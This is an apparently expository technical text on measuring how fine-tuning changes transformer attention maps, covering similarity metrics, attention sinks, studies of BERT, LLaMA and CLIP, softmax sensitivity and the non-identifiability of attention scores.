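JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ R) + ½ KL(Q ‖ R), where KL(P ‖ R) = Σ Pⱼ ln(Pⱼ / Rⱼ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two attention rows is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) when they attend to no tokens in common. Averaging it over all rows of a map weights every row equally.

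Some studies report the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(P ‖ Q) directly. It has no upper limit and becomes very large when fine-tuning pushes a formerly high score close to zero, so a few rows can dominate the average.

### How a separator token hides a change

Both measures can miss changes in a head that attends mainly to the separator token, SEP. In this example, fine-tuning reverses the order of importance of the actual words but leaves the score of SEP as it was:

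| One row of scores | the | plot | drags | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Before, without SEP | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| After, without SEP | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | |

The lower two rows leave out SEP and rescale the other scores so that they add up to 1 again. The measures then give very different results:

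| Measure | With SEP | Without SEP |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.997 | 0.457 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.020 | 0.198 |

In a heatmap of only the words, the darkest colour would move from "the" to "drags" after fine-tuning. With SEP included, the cosine similarity between the attention before and after fine-tuning is 0.997, so this change barely registers. Including SEP shrinks the Jensen-Shannon divergence less than it shrinks the cosine distance. The divergence falls by a factor of ten because the words receive a tenth of the attention.

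Leaving out SEP can also hide a change in how much attention it receives. If its score fell from 0.90 to 0.50 and the words kept their proportions, the cosine similarity would be 0.867 with SEP and exactly 1 without it. It is therefore best to report SEP's share of attention alongside the similarity of the words' scores. If that share is close to 1, the words' rescaled scores may be little more than noise.

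### In BERT, the last layers changed most

In an early comparison, Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT on seven GLUE tasks. They computed the cosine similarity between each head's attention maps before and after fine-tuning, using up to 1,000 validation examples per task. The last two layers changed most on every task except QQP. Fine-tuned BERT beat the untuned model by an average of 35.9 percentage points, and the researchers concluded that the last two layers encode the task-specific features responsible for this gain.

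The gain only weakly supports that conclusion, because the model's output layer was untrained before fine-tuning and its answers were close to arbitrary. On MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, it got 31.6% right with an F1 score of 0. Always answering "no" would give the same result, and always answering "yes" would score 68.4%. The fine-tuned model scored 82.3%, so most of the gain on this task required no change in attention. A fairer baseline would be a model with only its output layer trained.

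As on SST-2, the model scored lower on RTE when fine-tuned from random weights (52.7%) than from pre-trained weights (64.6%). The untuned model also scored 52.7%, so the model with random weights apparently learned nothing from fine-tuning on RTE. These comparisons don't separate the effect of attention from that of the rest of the model.

Special tokens complicate the comparison further. Kovaleva and colleagues found that BERT's earlier layers tended to attend to CLS and its later layers to SEP, on all seven tasks. In some heads, fine-tuning raised attention to nouns, direct objects or negation words, but these scores were negligible compared with those for CLS and SEP. Much of the measured change in the last two layers could therefore be a change in their attention to SEP.

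Some of the heads that mattered for the answer were outside the layers that had changed most. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads by giving every token the same attention score. The models for STS-B and RTE both relied on two heads, one in the second layer and one in the fourth, that gave high scores to words occurring in both sentences. Disabling other heads sometimes improved the results. On RTE, disabling the entire first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, though this gain amounts to only about nine of the 277 validation examples.

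Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, found the same pattern across layers when they measured the change in attention with Jensen-Shannon divergence. They fine-tuned the larger BERT, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, on SST-2, MRPC and MNLI. Attention changed little in the low and middle layers but drastically in the last layers.

On each dataset, they also fine-tuned two models that differed only in the random seed. On MNLI and SST-2, the two models had similar attention in the low and middle layers but diverged in the last ones. On MRPC, the smallest of the three datasets, they diverged from about the ninth layer. Fine-tuning also changes attention most in the last layers, so some of that change is probably due to chance.

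A large change in a late layer may also have built up from small changes in the layers below it. Hao and colleagues tested the layers more directly by resetting one at a time to its pre-trained weights and measuring how much the model's final output changed. Resetting any of the lower layers, up to about the tenth, had little effect, while resetting a middle or late layer had more. This test is better evidence than a comparison of maps because it intervenes in the model. But it resets a layer's feed-forward network along with its attention heads, so it can't show which was responsible.

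### A control task for negation

Zhao and Bethard (2020), in *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, proposed testing whether a changed head reflects the task by comparing the change with the one produced by an unrelated task. They used negation scope, the part of a sentence that a negation word applies to. In "she did not like the ending", the scope of "not" includes "like the ending".

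The researchers hypothesized that in a useful head, words inside the scope of a negation would attend to the negation word more than to any other token. Each head can then serve as a classifier without extra training. If a word's highest attention score falls on "not", the head has classified that word as in scope. Comparing these classifications with human annotations gives an F1 score, which combines the share of words classified as in scope that really are with the share of all in-scope words that the head finds.

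Before fine-tuning, the average head in the smaller BERT had an F1 score of 9.0 out of 100 for identifying the words in a negation's scope, and the best head, in layer 8, had 53.8. Labeling every word in-scope would score 50.7, but only 34% of those labels would be correct, against 76% of the best head's in-scope labels. In a regression, whether a word was in the scope explained far more of the variation in that head's attention than the word's distance from the negation word did.

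Zhao and Bethard then fine-tuned BERT to label the words inside the scope, using 662 annotated examples from Sherlock Holmes stories. For the control task, they kept the same texts and the same two labels but assigned each word in the vocabulary a label at random, so the model could only memorise the labels. They repeated each fine-tuning ten times. BERT learned both tasks well, with an F1 score of 92.8 on negation and an accuracy of 95.9% on the control task, counting only words seen in training.

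They ran the same test on the larger BERT and on two sizes of RoBERTa. The table gives the heads' F1 scores as negation classifiers:

| Heads | Pre-trained | After control task | After negation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT, average head | 9.0 | 9.0 | 11.1 |
| Smaller BERT, best head | 53.8 | 53.1 | 67.7 |
| Smaller RoBERTa, average head | 12.1 | 12.0 | 13.4 |
| Larger BERT, average head | 5.9 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
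| Larger RoBERTa, average head | 9.4 | 11.5 | 13.2 |

In the larger BERT, the average head improved from 5.9 to 8.0 after training on negation, but it improved slightly more after training on the control task, which used random labels. The first improvement is therefore not enough to show that the heads learned about negation. Only in the two smaller models did training on negation improve the average head significantly more than the control task did.

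Zhao and Bethard also tested whether the same heads tracked negation well in a second dataset of reviews, annotated under different rules. For the smaller BERT, the rank correlation between the heads' scores on the two datasets was 0.415 before fine-tuning, 0.409 after the control task and 0.516 after the negation task. Fine-tuning on negation therefore made the heads that tracked it in one dataset somewhat more likely to track it in the other. In the larger BERT, the control task reduced this correlation from 0.482 to 0.006, so learning arbitrary labels can disrupt a pattern that pre-training produced.

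There is modest evidence that attention encodes negation. The average head gained only two points in the smaller BERT, and the best head remained far below the fine-tuned model's score of 92.8, so the model must use other information. The gains were largest in layers 6 to 10, and heads that were good at the start didn't systematically gain more than others. Zhao and Bethard didn't disable any heads, so their results can't show that the predictions depended on this pattern.

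The developer of a film-review classifier could apply this method by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the same reviews with random labels. If attention to words like "drags" rises just as much in that copy, the rise in the first copy is not evidence that the head has learned about sentiment.

### Attention sinks survive instruction tuning

In large language models, the problem of the dominant token is even greater. Most heads have an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the attention whatever the text says, and it is usually the first token. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of the attention on average. They compared base models with their chat versions, which developers had trained further to follow instructions:

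| Model | Heads with a sink, base | Heads with a sink, chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 88.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.0% | 98.9% |

Gu and colleagues call the effect of instruction tuning insignificant, which fits the three Llama models. But in Mistral-7B, about 94 of 1,024 heads fell below the threshold, which seems notable. Changes that don't cross the threshold also go uncounted. For example, a head whose attention to the first token dropped from 0.95 to 0.35 would still count as having a sink.

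The sinks come from pre-training. When Gu and colleagues pre-trained small models, sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps and then became stronger. They don't depend on meaning, since 91% of the heads in Llama-3-8B still had one when the input was random tokens. The first token's value vector is also much shorter than those of other tokens, so a high score there may add little to the head's output. Because a base model and its chat version both have these sinks, the raw cosine similarity between their attention maps can be close to 1 even if the chat model attends to quite different words.

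### Which changed heads matter in larger models

Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, excluded the attention sink from their comparison. They studied RankLLaMA, a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned with LoRA to rank texts by their relevance to a search query. For each head, they measured the attention between certain kinds of tokens as a share of all attention that did not go to the first token. Using 1,000 pairs of queries and relevant texts, they compared these shares before and after fine-tuning.

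In layers 8 to 22, the text attended more to the query after fine-tuning, which makes sense for this task. Attention to rare words rose in layers 8 to 19 and fell in the layers above. Attention between identical words mostly fell, especially from layer 11 onwards, even though matching words are a classic sign of relevance. So a model can evidently get better at a task while attending less to the words a person would expect it to use.

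Perlman and colleagues also tested which changes mattered by resetting some attention matrices to their values before fine-tuning. They scored the rankings from 0 to 1 on 50 queries with 100 texts each. The base model scored 0.199 and the fully fine-tuned model 0.911. A model that kept the attention updates only in a block of six layers between layers 10 and 18 scored more than 0.4 above the base model. But the feed-forward networks kept their LoRA updates throughout, so some of that gain may have come from them.

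In the reverse test, restoring the old attention matrices in layers 13 to 18 hurt performance the most. The important layers therefore overlapped with those where attention to the query and to rare words had risen. This evidence is more convincing than a comparison of maps alone, but it doesn't show that these particular attention patterns caused the improvement.

The layers that change most are often not the important ones. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned four models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much each head changed. To estimate which components mattered, they masked informative words in the input, such as the sentiment words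 in a review, and used gradients to calculate how much each connection in the model contributed to the resulting change in the answer.

The 400 strongest connections preserved at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. They mostly linked components in a few layers, which were largely unrelated to the layers whose attention had changed most. Which layers changed most depended on the model and the task, so BERT's pattern of change in the last layers is not a general rule.

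Li and colleagues also report that smaller models changed more, with average divergences of about 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B. Values of 7 to 10 are very high. For a head that had put all its attention on one token, a divergence of 7 would mean that fine-tuning reduced that token's score to about 0.0009. A few scores close to zero may have inflated these averages, and the models differ in more than size, so the results don't show that size alone explains the gap.

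*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that errors in the training data changed the attention maps of GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2 very little, even when they damaged performance. In the two smaller models, most of the change was in the first layers.

### Reasoning heads after supervised and reinforcement training

Developers now often train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, investigated which attention heads become important during this training. Like Li and colleagues, they used gradients to estimate how much each connection contributed to the output, and kept only the strongest connections. They called a head "emergent" if it was among the selected components after training but not before. They didn't compare attention maps.

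Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had 56 selected heads at the start. The number of emergent heads depended on the kind of training:

| Training | Emergent heads |
|---|---|
| Distillation (learning from a stronger model's answers) | 32 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems | 19 |
| Reinforcement learning on simpler word problems | 20 |

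In supervised fine-tuning, about half of the emergent heads appeared within the first 100 steps, and most remained until the end. In reinforcement learning, heads appeared and disappeared, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search that tests heads and keeps the useful ones.

The contrast may be partly due to the learning rate, which was 40 times higher in supervised fine-tuning than in the main reinforcement-learning run. It was also less clear in a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, where reinforcement learning produced many more emergent heads after 500 steps. "Emergent" also depends on a cut-off, so a head that was just below it before training and just above it afterwards counts as new, even if its contribution hardly changed.

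To check whether the emergent heads were needed, Park and colleagues set the output of five to ten of them to zero. The results on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 difficult mathematics problems, were mixed:

- In the distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, the score fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, or by about one problem.
- In the distilled model with 7 billion parameters, it rose from 40.0% to 53.3%.
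- Removing the heads that had emerged in supervised fine-tuning reduced the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 13.3% to 0.

Even the collapse to zero is hard to interpret, because setting a head's output to zero also removes whatever it contributes to every text, which later layers may depend on. In the smaller distilled model, removing heads associated with trivia questions also reduced the score to zero. On another mathematics benchmark, Park and colleagues tried the less disruptive test of replacing each head's output with its average. Accuracy fell from about 60% to about 50%, both for reasoning heads and for heads from the original model. These experiments suggest that post-training changes which heads matter, but they don't establish a distinct set of reasoning heads.

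Other studies found that further training mostly strengthens existing heads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined heads involved in a model's tendency to agree with the user's opinion. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. This comparison exaggerates the increase because the heads were chosen for being the strongest after tuning. Across the early heads as a group, the fitted slope was 1.33, which suggests an increase of about a third.

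*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) similarly found that the heads that help represent the task in a prompt largely overlap between base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The base models had fewer of these heads for most tasks, but the heads' effects were comparable in both versions.

### Little-known facts and attention to the subject

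In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) present a theory of how fine-tuning on factual questions should change attention and why this would affect the answers. When asked "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?", a model can answer from what it has stored about him or guess a common occupation such as "actor". They argue that fine-tuning on little-known facts encourages guessing, even if the facts are true and the model saw them in pre-training.

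The theory uses a transformer with one layer and one head, which reads one token for the subject and one for the type of question. Each token contributes to the answer in proportion to its attention score. For example, the question token might support the generic answer "actor" with a strength of 2, while the subject token supports the correct answer with a strength of 3 for a famous person and 1 for an obscure one.

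| Attention to subject | Support for "actor" | Support for correct answer, famous person | Support for correct answer, obscure person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

When attention to the subject falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the model still answers correctly about the famous person but wrongly calls the obscure one an actor. The value matrix still stores the correct fact, but the lower attention gives it too little weight in the output.

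Ghosal and colleagues derive how a training step on one fact changes the combined query-key matrix, W:

change in W ∝ (s_rel − p_rel) × (φ(s) − φ(p)) φ(p)ᵀ

Here φ(s) and φ(p) are the vectors of the subject and question tokens, and s_rel and p_rel measure how much attending more to each token would help the model give the correct answer. For a little-known fact, the subject token often helps less than the question token, so the first bracket is negative and attention shifts to the question token. All questions of the same type share that token, so the shift also affects questions about other people.

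To test this on a real model, they fine-tuned Llama-7B on questions about either well-known or little-known subjects. Both training sets covered the same three types of question and had the same answers ("USA", "soccer" and "actor"), while the test questions had other answers. The model trained on well-known subjects reached 44.5% accuracy, compared with 37.4% for the one trained on little-known subjects. It also attended significantly more to the subject of the test questions.

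The attention scores and the accuracy both changed as the theory predicted, so this is stronger evidence than a comparison of maps without a hypothesis. But the study compares two fine-tuned models with each other, so it doesn't show whether either attended less to the subject than the original model had. Ghosal and colleagues also didn't restore the attention in Llama-7B to see whether the correct answers came back.

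### Heatmaps of an image model under full fine-tuning and LoRA

Xia (2026), in *Attention Heatmap Drift in a Contrastively Pretrained Vision–Language Model*, offers small-scale evidence from CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions. Xia fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on two tasks, classifying satellite photographs and classifying pet breeds. The study covered every combination of task, method (full fine-tuning or LoRA), four learning rates and five random seeds, for a total of 80 runs.

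Xia used entropy to measure how evenly the CLS token spreads its attention over the 49 patches of each image. Entropy is highest when all patches receive the same score, so a drop means attention became more concentrated. On the satellite images, full fine-tuning reduced entropy by 3.99% at the highest learning rate and increased it by 1.83% at the lowest. LoRA increased it by 0.68% to 1.50% across all four learning rates. Entropy fell most in the last layer on the pet images, by 20.3% under full fine-tuning and 11.5% under LoRA at the highest learning rate.

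Runs in which attention stayed broader also kept more of CLIP's general ability. Before fine-tuning, CLIP correctly classified 60.2% of the images in CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset, without any training on them. After fine-tuning on satellite images, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 averaged 11.3% with full fine-tuning and 45.1% with LoRA. The correlation between entropy change and this accuracy was 0.61 across the satellite-image runs and 0.90 across the pet-image runs. The learning rate may explain much of this correlation, because a higher rate may both concentrate attention and erase older abilities. Xia therefore treats the maps as a description of how the model changed, not an explanation of its predictions.

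LoRA and full fine-tuning aren't necessarily equally effective at the same learning rate. At the lowest rate, LoRA reached only 19.1% accuracy on the pet images, so its heatmaps may have stayed the same because the model had barely learned the task. Entropy also measures only how concentrated attention is, so it wouldn't change if attention moved from a dog's face to the grass and remained equally concentrated. In a version of CLIP with smaller patches, full fine-tuning on satellite images increased entropy by 3.57%, while a comparable run on the main model reduced it by 0.14%, so even the direction of the change may not carry over to other image models.

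## Why a small weight change can change the explanation

Fine-tuning rotated BERT's attention parameter matrices by less than five degrees, yet it changed the attention maps of the last layers considerably. This is partly because a modest shift in the logits can change the order of the scores after the softmax, and every changed layer alters the input to the layers above it. Large weight changes also sometimes leave the map almost the same, because the map doesn't show the output-value circuit.

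### From changed matrices to changed scores

Written out with the projection weights, the attention logit between a token with the vector x and a token with the vector x_j is:

z_j = x W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / √d

Fine-tuning adds a change to both matrices, so their product becomes:

(W_Q + Δ_Q)(W_K + Δ_K)ᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ + Δ_Q W_Kᵀ + W_Q Δ_Kᵀ + Δ_Q Δ_Kᵀ

The two middle terms account for most of the change, and they can reinforce each other. For example, if every query and key grew by 2.5%, every logit would grow by about 5%.

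The next step is the softmax. If a_i is the score of token i, its derivative is:

∂a_i / ∂z_j = a_i (δ_ij − a_j)

Here δ_ij is 1 if i and j are the same token and 0 otherwise. Raising a token's logit therefore raises its own score at the rate a_i(1 − a_i), which peaks when the score is 0.5, and lowers all the other scores. In this example, fine-tuning moves two logits by about 5%:

| Token | Logit before | Score before | Logit after | Score after |
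|---|---|---|---|---|
| drags | 8.0 | 0.60 | 7.6 | 0.41 |
| plot | 7.5 | 0.37 | 7.9 | 0.56 |
| the | 5.0 | 0.03 | 5.0 | 0.03 |

The darkest word in the heatmap changes from "drags" to "plot". A change of 5% sounds small, but the ratio of two scores depends only on the difference between their logits:

a_1 / a_2 = exp(z_1 − z_2)

The difference between "drags" and "plot" was only 0.5, and fine-tuning changed it to −0.3. The score for "drags" went from 1.65 times the score for "plot" to 0.74 times.

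*Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) proves that the absolute changes in a row's softmax scores add up to no more than the largest change in any logit. In the example, they add up to 0.38, and the limit is 0.4.

### Most small changes have less effect

The example is close to the worst case, because the two largest logits move in opposite directions. If all three logits grew by 5%, the scores would be 0.61, 0.36 and 0.03, almost the same as before. Adding the same amount to every logit would not change the scores.

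A change unrelated to the input also largely cancels out. Suppose the query and key behind the logit of 8.0 have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Moving the key by 2.5% of its length in the query's direction then raises the logit by 0.4. In a head of size 64, a random direction has a typical cosine similarity with the query of only 1/8, so a random move of the same length changes the logit by about 0.05. Random changes of this size would almost never reverse a difference of 0.5.

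However, fine-tuning computes each update from the training examples rather than at random, so the update tends to point in directions that matter for similar texts. Shiromani's measurements fit this, since reinforcement learning changed a model's predictions hundreds of times as much as random weight changes of the same size. Even a small weight change may therefore alter the order of the attention scores.

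How much a head's scores can move also depends on how it spread its attention before. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derive a limit on the softmax's sensitivity from the two highest scores in a row, a₁ and a₂:

sensitivity ≤ a₁ (1 − a₁ + a₂)

The limit is highest, at 0.5, when two tokens share all the attention equally, and it is 0.46 for "drags" and "plot" in the example. A head is robust when one token scores far above the rest. For a head with logits of 8.0, 4.0 and 3.0, the limit is only 0.04. If its first two logits also move towards each other by 0.4 each, the top score falls from 0.98 to 0.95 and the darkest word stays the same.

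The limit is also low for rows with evenly spread attention, at 0.008 for 128 equal scores. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) gives a bound with a similar implication. The bound grows exponentially with the spread of the logits and shrinks as the number of tokens rises. But a low limit on absolute changes doesn't make a heatmap stable. If one of the 128 logits rises by 0.4, its token's score goes from 0.0078 to 0.0116. Software that scales the colours to the highest score would then show that token as the darkest by far.

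A dominant attention score can also be misleading if it belongs to an attention sink such as SEP. A small weight change hardly affects that score, but it can reorder the other words as easily as if SEP were absent, because the ratio between two words' scores depends only on their logits.

### Changes in lower layers reach the heads above

The queries and keys in BERT's twelfth layer depend on the eleven layers before it. When fine-tuning changes those layers, a head's scores in the twelfth layer can change even if its own matrices have not. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) uses a first-order approximation to derive that, when the changes are small, their combined effect on the output is approximately the sum of each layer's effect.

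The size of the sum depends on the directions of the shifts. If each of the eleven layers shifts a token's vector by 2% of its length, the total is 22% when all the shifts point the same way, but only about 7% when they point in unrelated directions. *Fixup Initialization* (2019), a paper on residual networks in general, describes the two extremes. The network stays stable even when the layers change drastically if their updates cancel out, but tiny changes in each layer can alter the whole network if the updates align.

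Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, measured the accumulation in untrained transformers of different depths. They changed the weights at random and recorded the squared change in the output. The result depended on where the model normalises its vectors (rescales them to a standard size):

- In the original design, which BERT follows, normalisation comes after each residual connection. The squared change grew in proportion to the number of layers, so a model with 24 layers would show twice the change of one with 12.
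- Many later models normalise the input of each attention or feed-forward block instead. The squared change then grew with the logarithm of the number of layers, so going from 12 to 24 layers would add only about a fifth.

These formulas fitted random changes almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). The fit was weaker for real updates from the Adam optimiser (R² = 0.75), though the original design still showed much larger changes. Liu and colleagues expect the effect to shrink as training advances, so a pre-trained model probably amplifies changes less than these untrained ones did. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes a similar balance in language models, where attention and feed-forward blocks enlarge a disturbance, normalisation shrinks it, and residual connections carry it to later layers.

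*Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024) proves that, in a single attention layer with random weights, replacing one token's vector can make a constant fraction of all tokens move nearly all their attention to that token, even in a long text. This requires a particular replacement, which may differ from the old vector by as much as the old vector's length. Fine-tuning would rarely alter a vector that much, so the theorem shows only what the softmax permits.

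To test whether a late-layer head's attention changed because of its own weights or because of the layers below it, a developer can feed the pre-trained model's vectors into the head's fine-tuned W_Q and W_K and compute the attention map. If this map resembles the one from before fine-tuning, the lower layers caused most of the change.

### What a position contains in the upper layers

In deeper layers, the vector at a position is also less closely tied to the input token there. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each vector in pre-trained BERT. The token at the vector's own position contributed a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, a different token contributed the most at 30% of positions.

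The word's identity mostly survives this mixing. Using a learned linear map, Brunner and colleagues could still identify the word at a position from its last-layer vector in 93% of cases. Labeling a late-layer score with a word is therefore reasonable, but that word may account for only about a tenth of the head's input at that position.

Fine-tuning seems to disturb this link further. Brunner and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MRPC and CoLA, then tried to match each vector leaving the last layer with the vector that had entered it at the same position. When they matched vectors by straight-line distance, they succeeded far less often than with the pre-trained model. The success rate dropped much less when they matched by angle, which suggests that fine-tuning mainly changed the vectors' lengths. The classification uses only the CLS vector from the last layer, so changes to the other vectors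 leaving that layer don't affect the training loss.

### The same map with different values

Suppose that a head gives "drags" a score of 0.6 and "plot" a score of 0.4, and that fine-tuning leaves these scores alone but triples the length of the value vector of "plot":

| Token | Score | Value size before | Contribution before | Value size after | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drags | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
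| plot | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |

"Plot" now contributes twice as much as "drags", although "drags" is still darker in the heatmap. Multiplying each score by the size of its value vector would reveal this change, but not every change in the output-value circuit. Fine-tuning could also reverse a value vector without changing its size or the score, so that a word that used to support the verdict "negative" now counts against it.

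There is evidence of this in BERT, where W_V and W_O moved considerably further than W_Q and W_K on the GLUE tasks. Radiya-Dixit and Wang found a similar imbalance when they adapted BERT only by setting some of its pre-trained weights to zero. The learned selection tended to zero more weights in W_Q and W_K than in W_V and W_O, so fewer weights in the output-value circuit were apparently dispensable. This is weaker evidence than the displacements, because the selection began with the smallest weights zeroed, and these may be more common in W_Q and W_K.

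How much the head's output changes when the heatmap is reordered also depends on the value vectors. When the scores of "drags" and "plot" changed from 0.60 and 0.37 to 0.41 and 0.56, about 0.19 of the attention moved from "drags" to "plot". The head's output therefore changed by about 0.19 times the difference between the two words' value vectors. If these vectors are almost the same, as they might be for two words with similar meanings, the output hardly changes even though the heatmap looks quite different.

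### Different maps with the same output

For long texts, two maps can differ and still give exactly the same output. The simplest case is a head of size 1, in which every value is a single number. Let three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3:

Scores 0.20, 0.60, 0.20: 0.20 × 1 + 0.60 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 = 2
Scores 0.45, 0.10, 0.45: 0.45 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 = 2

The middle token is the darkest in one heatmap and the lightest in the other, yet both rows of scores give the same output. The second row is the first plus 0.25 × (1, −2, 1). Adding this change doesn't affect the output because the three tokens have values 1, 2 and 3, and 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 0.

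Brunner and colleagues generalise this to heads of any size. Let a be a row of scores for n tokens, and let T be the table of their value vectors after multiplication by W_O. The head's output is aT. A change ã to the scores leaves the output as it was if:

ãT = 0

All changes that satisfy this equation form the null space of T. Its dimension, the number of independent directions it contains, is n minus the rank of T, and the rank can't exceed the head size. BERT's heads have size 64, so a text of 128 tokens leaves a null space of at least 128 − 64 = 64 dimensions. In Llama-2-7B, whose heads have size 128, a token that attends to 1,000 positions has a null space of at least 872 dimensions. Brunner and colleagues conclude that attention scores are not identifiable for texts with more tokens than the head size, meaning that the head's output doesn't uniquely determine them.

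Changing this part of the map doesn't affect the output, so training on such a text gives no direct signal about it. Fine-tuning can still shift it as a side effect, since every update to W_Q and W_K changes the whole row of logits. Some of the difference between two heatmaps may therefore not affect the prediction.

The argument doesn't apply to every fine-tuned BERT. If a text has no more than 64 tokens and the value vectors are linearly independent, the null space is empty. The MRPC sentence pairs that Brunner and colleagues used had 58 tokens on average, and most single sentences are shorter.

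### Valid scores and key vectors restrict the freedom

The scores in an alternative row must also add up to 1, which removes one dimension and leaves 63 in the example with 128 tokens. They can't be negative either, but softmax scores are always above zero, so they can change at least slightly in every remaining direction. The possible change can be tiny if one token already receives nearly all the attention. With scores of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and the same values of 1, 2 and 3, the first score could only range from 0.97 to 0.985.

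Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object that Brunner and colleagues ignored how a head computes its scores (*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*). An alternative attention map counts only if the head could produce it from queries and keys. With keys of length 64, the table of logits has a rank of at most 64. Most possible tables for a text of more than 64 tokens have a higher rank, so the head cannot produce them.

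They tested this on film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they randomly generated 1,000 alternative attention maps that had valid scores and gave the same output. The head could not have produced any of these maps, because each required logits of a higher rank than the head can generate.

This result narrows the original claim but doesn't refute it. A random table almost always has the highest possible rank, so a random search was unlikely to find an alternative even if many exist. Bhardwaj and colleagues still think attention scores are prone to being non-unique.

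The limit on rank applies to the whole map, but a heatmap often shows a single row. In BERT's last layer, only the CLS row affects the classification, and a single row of logits has rank at most 1, so the limit doesn't restrict it. For a single review whose token vectors are linearly independent, a different W_Q and W_K could produce any valid row of scores for CLS. But the same matrices would also have to work for every other review, which is a much stricter condition.

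Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, proves that the input-output function of a stack of softmax attention layers, taken over all inputs, almost always determines the query-key product of every layer, expressed in terms of the original input. The non-uniqueness that Brunner and colleagues found therefore concerns the scores for one text and need not extend to the model as a whole.

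Konda's networks have one head per layer and no feed-forward networks, so the theorem doesn't directly cover BERT. The information may also be very hard to recover in practice. One way to identify the products uses the function's derivatives at zero input, up to the third order for one layer, the seventh for two, the nineteenth for three and the fifty-fifth for four. A developer who compares two models on a few hundred texts has far less information than this.

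### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the map that can't affect the output. They call what remains effective attention:

effective attention = A − (projection of A onto the null space of T)

For the head with the values 1, 2 and 3, both rows of scores have the same effective attention of 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These numbers still give an output of 2, but they can't be read as proportions because they add up to only 0.86, and in other cases some are negative. Effective attention also depends on the value vectors. Here the third token has the highest effective attention because it has the largest value.

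*On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) offers a version whose scores always add up to 1. These scores can be negative, although the paper argues that they can't. For the values 0, 1 and 2 and the scores 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the paper's projection gives 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09.

Brunner and colleagues compared raw and effective attention in BERT on Wikipedia texts of up to 128 tokens. The two were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverged as the texts got longer. In the middle layers, average raw attention to SEP was high but average effective attention to it was not, so the high raw attention apparently didn't affect the output.

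In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) fine-tuned the smaller BERT on RTE, MRPC, QNLI, SST-2 and STS-B, then repeated the comparison by Kovaleva and colleagues with both standard and effective attention. The last two layers changed most in both cases, so the earlier finding about BERT's last layers probably does not come from attention scores that have no effect on the output.

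Raw and effective attention differed more in which tokens they highlighted. In the last layer's row for CLS, SEP no longer dominated in effective attention on any task except SST-2, and nouns, verbs and pronouns received more attention. Attention to CLS itself stayed about the same. Sun and Marasović also used an image classifier to sort 1,000 maps per task by visual pattern. Vertical stripes, which usually mean that all tokens attend to a special token, made up 18% to 36% of the raw maps but only 5% to 15% of the effective ones.

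These differences are surprisingly large for such short texts. On MRPC, the share of vertical stripes fell from 31.8% to 13.0%, although many of its sentence pairs have fewer than 64 tokens and should have identical raw and effective maps. Padding may be the reason. Software often fills short texts up to a fixed length, here 128 tokens, and including the filler tokens in the calculation would create a null space where the real text has none. A repeat of the analysis could avoid this by computing effective attention from the real tokens only.

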